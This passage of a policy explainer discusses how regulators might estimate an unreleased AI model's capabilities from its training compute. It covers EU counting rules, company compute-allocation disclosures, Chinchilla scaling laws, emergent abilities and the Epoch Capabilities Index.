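|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public | No | Yes, with the samples the developer threw away |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Not required |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Not required |
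| Training reward models | No | Not required |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses or merges | Unclear | Yes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Not required |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No | Not required |

The two approaches differ most clearly on synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, because the developer needed them all to find the 10. Epoch AI gives the example of phi-4, a small Microsoft model from 2024. Generating its synthetic data with a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, and even there the choice of rule changes the total by less than the Commission's margin of error.

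That is reassuring about 2024, but developers now use models for much more than writing training text. Epoch AI mentions Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot, had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Models also filter, grade and rewrite data that people wrote. It is hard to say which of this work counts as generating data. Tracing it is also laborious, because a developer may generate a dataset long before a run and use only part of it.

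### Distillation and reward models

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", can leave much more compute uncounted than synthetic data can. It takes compute to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student. The Commission exempts the teacher's training from the count. It doesn't mention running the teacher, but this probably counts under the general rule because it contributes directly to what the student can do.

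DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the student's reported compute would be about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The ratio may well not hold, since DistilBERT was tiny by current standards and its tests were much easier than today's. But the student's total would still understate the compute behind the model, and nobody could estimate by how much from that total alone.

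It is sensible to leave out the teacher's compute, because one teacher can train many students, and adding its full compute to each would count the same operations many times. The exemption does little harm if the teacher has its own report. But a developer may keep the teacher in-house, where the EU's duties mostly don't apply, and then its compute may not appear in any report. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, and released them while Behemoth was still in training. For a regulator interested in unreleased models, the teacher is probably the most important omission, because it is itself unreleased and likely to be stronger than its students.

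Reward models are a less visible case. They score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, so their quality limits what the model can learn. Building one can involve generating millions of answers and training on them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" and reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Commission exempts the training of reward models and doesn't mention the compute used to run them. A developer can also reuse a good reward model for several generations of models, which makes it hard to assign its compute to any one of them.

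When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, so any reasonable counting rule gave almost the same total. The choice of rule matters more as the other parts of training grow.

### Counting a whole company

The Commission doesn't count experiments that benefit a model only through what people learned from them. This keeps the total for a run manageable, but much of a developer's progress comes from such experiments, and a report on a single run contains no information about them.

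Outsiders can already estimate how much compute some companies have. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) used OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power of 1.9 gigawatts to estimate that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An estimate based on reported cloud spending was broadly similar. Anthropic paid nearly \$10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

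It is harder to find out what the companies use the chips for. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic's stock-market filing leaves out how much of the company's contracted computing capacity suppliers have delivered and how much is in use. Anthropic has published figures for one week of its research, July 13–20, 2026. Safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute that week and research done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

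In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outsiders check these reports (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The group's main aim is to slow AI development, and it sees these disclosures as the first step. They would also be useful to a regulator who doesn't share that aim.

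*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report the way it divides its compute. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and the code, data or model involved. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable, convert the different chips into one unit, and estimate how much capacity was idle. Every two weeks or so it would publish the split, and a third-party auditor would check it. In the paper's made-up example, 64% of compute goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% to serving customers, 7% is idle, and the rest goes to smaller uses such as safety research and misuse detection.

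Almost everything the Commission's list exempts, including teacher models, reward models, failed runs and exploratory research, would fall into that 64%. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP at 35% utilisation takes about 80 million H100-hours. A company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents has about 3.7 billion H100-hours in 90 days, and 64% of that is about 2.3 billion. On these assumptions, a report on the run would cover about 3% of the compute the company used that quarter to improve its models. Officials could also see the research share rise or fall from one disclosure to the next, well before a new model appeared.

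The published split would not show which model benefited, but an auditor could find out from the underlying log, which links each job to its code, its data and the job that started it. The auditor could also recalculate a model's total under American or European rules, or add the teacher model's compute, which both sets of rules leave out.

The proposal has several difficulties. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't crisply separate research that makes models more capable from other research. They would count work that falls into both categories as capabilities research, which is cautious but could understate a company's safety work. Comparing different makes of chip requires conversion rates that people can dispute. It is also unclear which chips to count as a company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that cloud partners run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their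 own chips and share the revenue. At Google and Meta, the AI laboratories use only part of the company's compute.

Verification is the greatest difficulty. Lifland says that auditors have to confirm both that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims and that there are no others they can't see. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or soon. But David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the technical tools for policing a treaty aren't ready to deploy. These views are compatible if the first two sources assume a company that cooperates and David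 assumes one with a reason to cheat. An audit of a cooperative company could probably start with existing records.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure might misreport. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. When Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal a day later, they added that they were "not very confident in any given detail". If the 6% refers to total compute, then for a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents it is about 220 million H100-hours a quarter, enough for two runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP and most of a third. A regulator worried about one large unreported run would still need reports on individual runs.

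## From compute to pre-training loss

Once officials have a compute figure they trust, they can use scaling laws to try to estimate how well the finished model will predict text. Researchers derive a scaling law by training a set of small models with the same methods, measuring the loss of each, and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to a model that nobody has trained yet.

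### Two laws and a correction

Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, led the work that made scaling laws a standard tool. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in compute, provided that neither of the other two held the model back. For compute, their law is

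$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}, \qquad C_0 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

Under this law, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, whatever the starting point. The formula sets no minimum loss, so it implies that the loss would approach zero with enough compute. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not be right, but they saw no flattening in their data.

They also worked out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more training tokens, and recommended using most of it for a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow a little more than fivefold and the data less than twofold. Other developers built models in this way. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

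Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Their formula for the loss is

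$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (not chips, as in the hardware count) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.34$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from the limited number of training tokens. More compute can reduce both terms but not $E$.

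The disagreement came largely from how the two teams ran their experiments. Kaplan and colleagues used the same training length and learning-rate schedule (the plan for how much the model changes at each step) for every model. They estimated how well shorter training would work from results partway through long runs, before the learning rate had come down, so training on less data looked less effective than it is. Most of their models were also much smaller than the other team's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) closely reproduces the 2020 law by copying the original batch size, schedule and practice of leaving some parameters out of the count. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also cites the difference in counting as a cause.

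*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original Chinchilla runs from the colours of the points in a published chart, fitted the formula again and got significantly different constants. The original team had averaged its fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the software stop before it found the best fit. One of the original lead authors confirmed this. The team had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which alone raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The refitted constants are $E = 1.817$, $A = 482.0$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.4$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

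The refit implies that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla had, while the original constants implied about 70. The refit did not change the advice to grow model size and data together, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports. The correction matters mainly to people using the formula to predict loss.

### What ten times the compute does to loss

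If a developer trains with 20 tokens per parameter, the formula from the previous section, $C \approx 6ND$, becomes $C \approx 120N^2$. The compute figure alone then determines both the size of the model and the number of training tokens.

| | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
| Penalty for model size, original constants | 0.052 | 0.035 |
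| Penalty for data, original constants | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Loss, original constants | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| Loss, refitted constants | 1.91 | 1.88 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 2.5% with the original constants and by 1.7% with the refitted ones. With the original constants, the larger model gives the correct token about 5% more probability on average.

Most of the loss is $E$, which no amount of training can remove. Ten times the compute reduces the part above $E$ by 29%. The formula doesn't show whether a drop of 0.05 in loss is a small or a large gain in ability.

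The curve is so flat that moderate errors in compute barely change the predicted loss. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are 30% off, and at $10^{26}$ FLOP an extra 30% lowers the loss by only about 0.004. The choice of constants matters much more, even though the original and refitted constants come from largely the same experiments. With the refitted constants, a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP has a higher loss than the original constants give for a model trained with a tenth as much. The original figure of 1.80 is even below the refitted floor of 1.817, so if the refit is right, no amount of compute would reach it.

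Both fits also extrapolate a long way, because all the runs behind them used well under $10^{23}$ FLOP.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

A developer can do much better than this with its own runs. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss from a simpler formula:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $b$ is negative, and $c$ plays the same role as $E$. OpenAI fitted the three constants to models it had trained with the same methods and at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates, the largest of those models took about $2 \times 10^{21}$.

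OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the large run started and used no results from that run. GPT-4's final loss fell on the curve, though the report gives no figure for the error.

This is good evidence that a scaling law can hold across four orders of magnitude, since OpenAI made the forecast before it knew the result. But it's only one run, and OpenAI had built its training methods specifically to behave the same way at every scale, because a developer can't feasibly tune a run of that size by trial and error. A developer whose methods work well on small models but badly on large ones would not get such an accurate forecast.

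### Where the laws hold and where they bend

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has since made a similar forecast that outsiders can check. It trained the Delphi models with budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, the team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance, using 300 times less compute than that run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, an error much smaller than the 2.5% change in loss from a tenfold increase in compute in the example above.

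Forecasts for Marin's next large run have been less accurate so far. The model is a mixture-of-experts with about 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, compared the project's official scaling law with 14 loss measurements from the first 15% of the run. The law, which is based on four smaller runs, was off by 0.058 on average. That is more than the drop in loss that the original Chinchilla constants predict when compute rises from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. Li and Liu also tried a different forecasting method that used the first few losses from the run, and its average error was 0.022. The official law may still be more accurate at the end of the run than it has been near the start.

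Even the Delphi result depends on which runs go into the fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) repeats the exercise with loss on worked solutions to school maths problems. It fits the law to the smallest models and tests it on the larger ones. When enough of the larger models are left out of the fit, the law's predictions of loss from compute become inaccurate.

A fit can also match the data closely and still extrapolate badly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of small runs, including one from Meta's Llama 3, and searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this came from careless fitting, since the standard method had missed the best fit by between 2%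 and 180%. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

These factors matter less to a regulator who is estimating loss from compute, because the curve is so flat that a large disagreement about compute can correspond to a small one about loss. Near $10^{26}$ FLOP, with the original constants, an error of 0.01 in loss is equivalent to an error of about a factor of 1.8 in compute. Estimating a developer's compute from a published loss would therefore be much less reliable.

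Some researchers now think the Chinchilla formula has the wrong form because it adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, which may interact. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula that couples the two, as an equation in the 2020 paper did. On runs far outside the fitted range, the coupled formula's prediction error ranged from a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's to nearly the same, depending on which runs were used for the fit.

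The formula also treats a token the model has seen ten times like a new one, because most of the runs it is based on went through their data less than once. In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied what happens when the data stay fixed and the compute keeps growing. With the usual approach, more passes over the data and larger models lead to overfitting, where the model learns its training text too closely and predicts new text worse. With 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small, the loss fell steadily again as the models grew. So a developer that has run short of text can get much less from extra compute than the formula predicts, though stronger weight decay can give somewhat better results than the usual approach.

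### Why a regulator cannot borrow the formula

If an official puts a reported compute total into the Chinchilla formula, the result is the loss that a 2022 training recipe would reach on a 2022 mixture of web pages, books, news and code. The unreleased model has a different recipe and data mixture, and its developer may measure loss on other text.

The same model's loss can vary greatly with the test text. Chinchilla's was 0.337 bits per byte on GitHub code and 1.111 on a set of maths problems. Measuring loss per byte of text makes models with different tokenisers comparable. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that constants like $C_0$ depend on the tokeniser and have no deeper meaning. They thought that changing the test text mostly shifted the loss by a fixed amount. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track how the gaps between test texts change with scale, and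 argue in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a single average hides these differences.

The advice on balancing model size and data seems to carry over better. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on a different web dataset and on GitHub code, the two still had to grow in nearly equal proportion. An official can therefore make a sensible guess at a model's size from its compute, but can't estimate its loss the same way.

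Recipes can differ by even more than the fits do. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the AI developer Magic, compares the company's models with leading models whose weights anyone can download. It projects that Magic's recipe would match their loss on held-out maths problems with between 15 and 127 times less compute. The true advantage could be smaller, because Magic chose the test and did the measuring, and part of its curve extends beyond its largest run. But even the low end is more than a tenfold step in compute, far larger than the Commission's 30% margin for counting errors. The loss on Magic's curve also falls by 9–16% with each tenfold step between $10^{21}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The "few per cent" in the example above therefore applies to large runs with one recipe and one kind of text, and a steeper curve is possible.

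Developers, at least the largest ones, probably already have the missing evidence that an official would need. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI withholds the model's size, training compute, data and training method, and the report's chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's own. OpenAI's 2026 chart plots loss against date, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team runs experiments that help reduce uncertainty before the company commits to a large run, according to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

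### What a report would have to include

To fit the curve independently, an official would need the following from the developer:

- the results of the small scaling runs, with the parameters, tokens, compute and final loss of each one, all measured on the same held-out text;
- the data volume of the large run, given both as tokens processed and as distinct tokens;
- the data mix and the tokeniser, for the small runs and the large one;
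- any changes to the recipe between the small runs and the large one.

The small runs matter most, because the official can't estimate the formula's constants without them. The Chinchilla formula has five constants, so the official would need at least five runs, and the experience with Marin's mixture-of-experts model suggests that a handful is too few. The larger of these runs are especially valuable because Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data, and projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest. The official should ask for every run in the series, since a developer could otherwise pick the ones that imply a weaker model. The official would also be wise to compute the whole range of losses that good fits allow, as Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend, rather than rely on a single curve.

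Data volume shows how the developer divided its compute between parameters and training tokens. With the original constants, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP at two tokens per parameter, roughly GPT-3's ratio, ends at a loss of 1.82. A run at 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the developer reports only total compute, the official has to assume that it was divided well. That is a fair assumption for an experienced company, but if it's wrong, the model is weaker than estimated. The count of distinct tokens would show whether the run repeated its data so often that the formula no longer applies.

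The official can use the data mix to judge whether the small runs are a fair guide to the large one. If a developer raised the share of code from a tenth to a third before the large run, the constants from the small runs would apply to a different training set. A short list of proportions would let the official notice the change but not correct for it.

None of the rules described earlier explicitly requires developers to report small-run results. Developers would resist such a requirement, because a full set of these results would reveal how efficient their methods are, which is among their most valuable secrets.

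It is easier to ask for a finished model's measured loss than to forecast it. A forecast is useful mainly for a run that has not started, such as the planned runs that Commerce's lapsed proposal would have covered. The developer may well have made its own forecast for such a run, and an official could ask for that forecast and the runs it was based on.

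## From loss to what a model can do

In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 0.05. A drop of that size can leave one skill almost unchanged and turn another from a near-certain failure into a frequent success. An official who has forecast a model's loss still needs to predict its skills from that loss, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how far this is possible.

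### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a chart of test scores against training compute, the scores stay at the level of guessing and then climb steeply. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about $10^{23}$. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about $10^{22}$ FLOP did no better than guessing, while some models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

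Scores on a task can stay flat as compute increases and then rise. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times the compute. An official who sees an earlier model fail at a dangerous task could likewise blame its design for a failure that more compute would fix.

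Officials also cannot keep a fixed list of the compute at which each skill appears. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these levels. In one study, training a model to follow instructions improved its performance on new tasks only at about $10^{23}$ FLOP, but another team soon got the same improvement from smaller models of a different design.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Much of the suddenness may come from the way researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, pointed out that a model gets no credit for a long sum unless every digit is right. If a task has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

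$$p^n = e^{-n\ell}, \qquad \ell = -\ln p$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on each step. For a task of 20 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 67% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Raising the model's chance of success on each step from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to its chance of completing the whole task. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.98 adds 55, although the per-step increase is smaller.

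Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by counting how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump became a steady improvement. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, but when they gave the models many more questions, even the smallest did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

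But the formula alone doesn't produce a sudden jump. Suppose the loss on each step fell by 29% with every tenfold increase in compute, as the reducible part of the loss did in the Chinchilla example. Ten times the compute would then raise success on the 20-step task from 12% to only 22%, and reaching 67% would take almost five tenfold increases. The jumps that Wei and colleagues charted took smaller increases in compute than that, so the loss on those skills probably fell much faster than the average loss, which a forecast of the average would have missed.

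Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, objected to one of the smoother scores, the Brier score, which measures how well a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. A model that ignores the question gets a better Brier score by giving four options equal probability than by always putting all its probability on the first, so a better score need not mean a better model. They also found that some abilities appear only once pre-training loss falls below a certain level, even when the scoring is continuous.

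*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also used a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Models trained on addition still fell into two separate groups when tested on longer numbers. For a skill like this, the result of a training run may depend partly on luck, which a compute report can't show. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them.

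The dispute matters less to a regulator than to a researcher, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing in real life. An attacker who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in, so the steep curve describes the harm correctly even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. An attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked can also try again. At a 12% success rate, ten independent attempts have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, so a model with a low test score may already be capable enough to cause harm.

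### Forecasts of test scores

Averages over many tests are much easier to forecast than single tests. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted one formula from compute to loss and another from loss $L$ to the average error rate on 17 tasks:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

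The constants $\epsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. A fit to smaller models, which together took a twentieth of the largest model's compute, predicted the largest model's average error rate to within 0.05–2.9%, depending on the training data. For four individual tasks, the predictions were off by between 2% and 82%. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, they were off by at least 26% with all three sets of training data.

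Even for the average, leaving one model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit raised the error in their best forecast from 0.05% to 10.6%. The formula also works only among models trained on the same data. They chose the 17 tasks because at least one small model already did clearly better than chance on each, so the tasks are poor stand-ins for a dangerous skill that no existing model has. The method didn't break down, though, when they added tasks on which the models were still close to guessing. The largest model took about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, less than a ten-thousandth of the American threshold.

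In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the standard benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training their own models. They found that three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores. The first, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within a family of models built in the same way, this ability rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and compute explained more than 90% of the variation in it.

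Across model families, compute was a much worse predictor. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Forecasts from the three ability numbers were accurate, but those from training FLOP were much worse, probably because some developers get far more ability out of each operation than others. Ruan and colleagues also published formulas that stayed accurate for models released later, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. They predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models. A few results from easy-to-run tests can therefore predict a difficult skill better than a compute total can.

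Schaeffer later examined with other colleagues why single tests remain hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it chooses incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the probability of every wrong answer changes as models grow.

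Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters on a set of school science questions. The probability of the correct answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) on about 90% of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong answers, the share fell to 40%, and scoring each question as right or wrong lowered it further. These errors don't cancel out over many questions. The Brier score, which had smoothed away the jumps in the 2023 paper, did little to make the results more predictable, so a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast.

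### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If averages are what researchers can forecast, an official needs a good average. Most benchmarks last only months or a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single one covers both GPT-3 and a current model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model $m$ an ability $a_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $d_b$ and a slope $s_b$, and predicts the model's score as

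$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(s_b\,(a_m - d_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so roughly four in five combinations of model and benchmark were missing. The method works despite the gaps because each model has scores on at least four benchmarks, and other models have scores on the same ones.

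The index does not use training compute as an input, so any relationship between the two is a finding and not a product of the method. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162.

### How closely compute tracks the index

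Ho and colleagues found that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they measured the slope within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models that shared a recipe. The average slope was equivalent to about 9 points on the published scale for every tenfold increase in compute. The slopes ranged from about 7 to 11, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest generation had the lowest.

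The gain looks larger across different developers and years, as the index scores from Epoch AI show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 2023 | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 94 |
| Gopher | 2021 | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | 104 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | $5 \times 10^{23}$ | 111 |
| PaLM | 2022 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 115 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $2 \times 10^{25}$ (estimate) | 126 |

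The score rises by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in compute from the first row to the last. The models rank in the same order by compute and by score, except that Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same compute and scored 7 points apart. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. The uncertainty is large for older models such as GPT-4, whose plausible range is 115 to 133.

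This line fits recent models badly. Extended to $10^{26}$ FLOP, it predicts a score of about 135. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took no more than $10^{26}$, and Fable 5.1 scored 164. If Fable 5.1 is one of them, the line underestimates its score by almost 30 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ranking models by compute can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI introduced in February 2025 as its largest model so far, scored 137, while o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scored 142.

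Epoch AI reports that general ability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. Training compute has mostly grown over time, so a strong correlation over several years may be of little use for comparing two models released in the same month, as an official would often have to do. This is hard to check on current models because companies publish few compute figures for their closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply from Epoch AI's staff under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

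### An average or one dangerous skill

Models that score well on one benchmark often score well on others. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a typical correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same field and 0.68 between tests in different fields, though it warns that comparing models released years apart inflates such figures. An index score is therefore a reasonable first guess about most skills. But the correlation between individual benchmarks and the index ranges from 0.46 to 0.96, and an official cannot know in advance where a new dangerous skill falls in that range.

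Developers also specialise. Ho and colleagues found that, relative to their general ability, Claude models did better on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on a benchmark of identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6 Astra leads the general index and the mathematics version, but Fable 5.1 beats it by 3 points in software engineering. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model built for a single purpose may get a low general score while being very capable in its own field.

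Epoch AI has a separate Cyber index for hacking ability. Its mathematics and software indices use subsets of the general benchmarks, but the Cyber index adds tests that the general index leaves out. A model with enough of these results can receive a Cyber score without having a general one. So even people with results from dozens of general benchmarks don't treat them as a sufficient measure of a model's hacking ability. An official who has only a compute total has to guess the general score first, then use it to make a less certain guess about hacking ability.

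An official deciding which developers to question can rely on a model's average performance, because a model that ranks high overall is more likely to have dangerous skills. To decide whether an unreleased model needs stronger security or should stay off the market, the official has to know about the specific dangerous skill. Finding software vulnerabilities, for example, combines most of the conditions under which forecasts do badly. It takes many steps, it usually fails if one step fails, and earlier models may have scored too close to zero for anyone to fit a curve to their results.

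A developer could improve such a forecast by testing smaller models with the same recipe on hacking tasks and recording how many steps each completes, not just whether it succeeds. Progress from 8 of 20 steps to 14 would be visible well before the first complete break-in. This helps only with skills that somebody has thought to test. Wei and colleagues noted that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can perform, since developers don't explicitly train it for most of them.

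## How better algorithms loosen the link

Scaling laws and index scores describe existing models, but a compute report concerns a new one. Developers have since found ways to get more out of each operation, such as using cleaner training data, a better architecture or a better optimiser.

Effective compute, $e \cdot C$, accounts for this progress by multiplying the physical training compute $C$ by the efficiency gain $e$. If developers now need a third of the operations they needed at the reference date to get the same result, $e$ is 3. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP then has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the official should use that number in the old scaling law.

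Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and training tokens is a simple example of an algorithmic improvement. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that this change alone cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

With the original Chinchilla constants, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP has a predicted loss of 1.80. If training recipes have become 30 times more efficient since then, the prediction falls to 1.76. This drop is almost as large as the one from increasing compute from $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP with an unchanged recipe.

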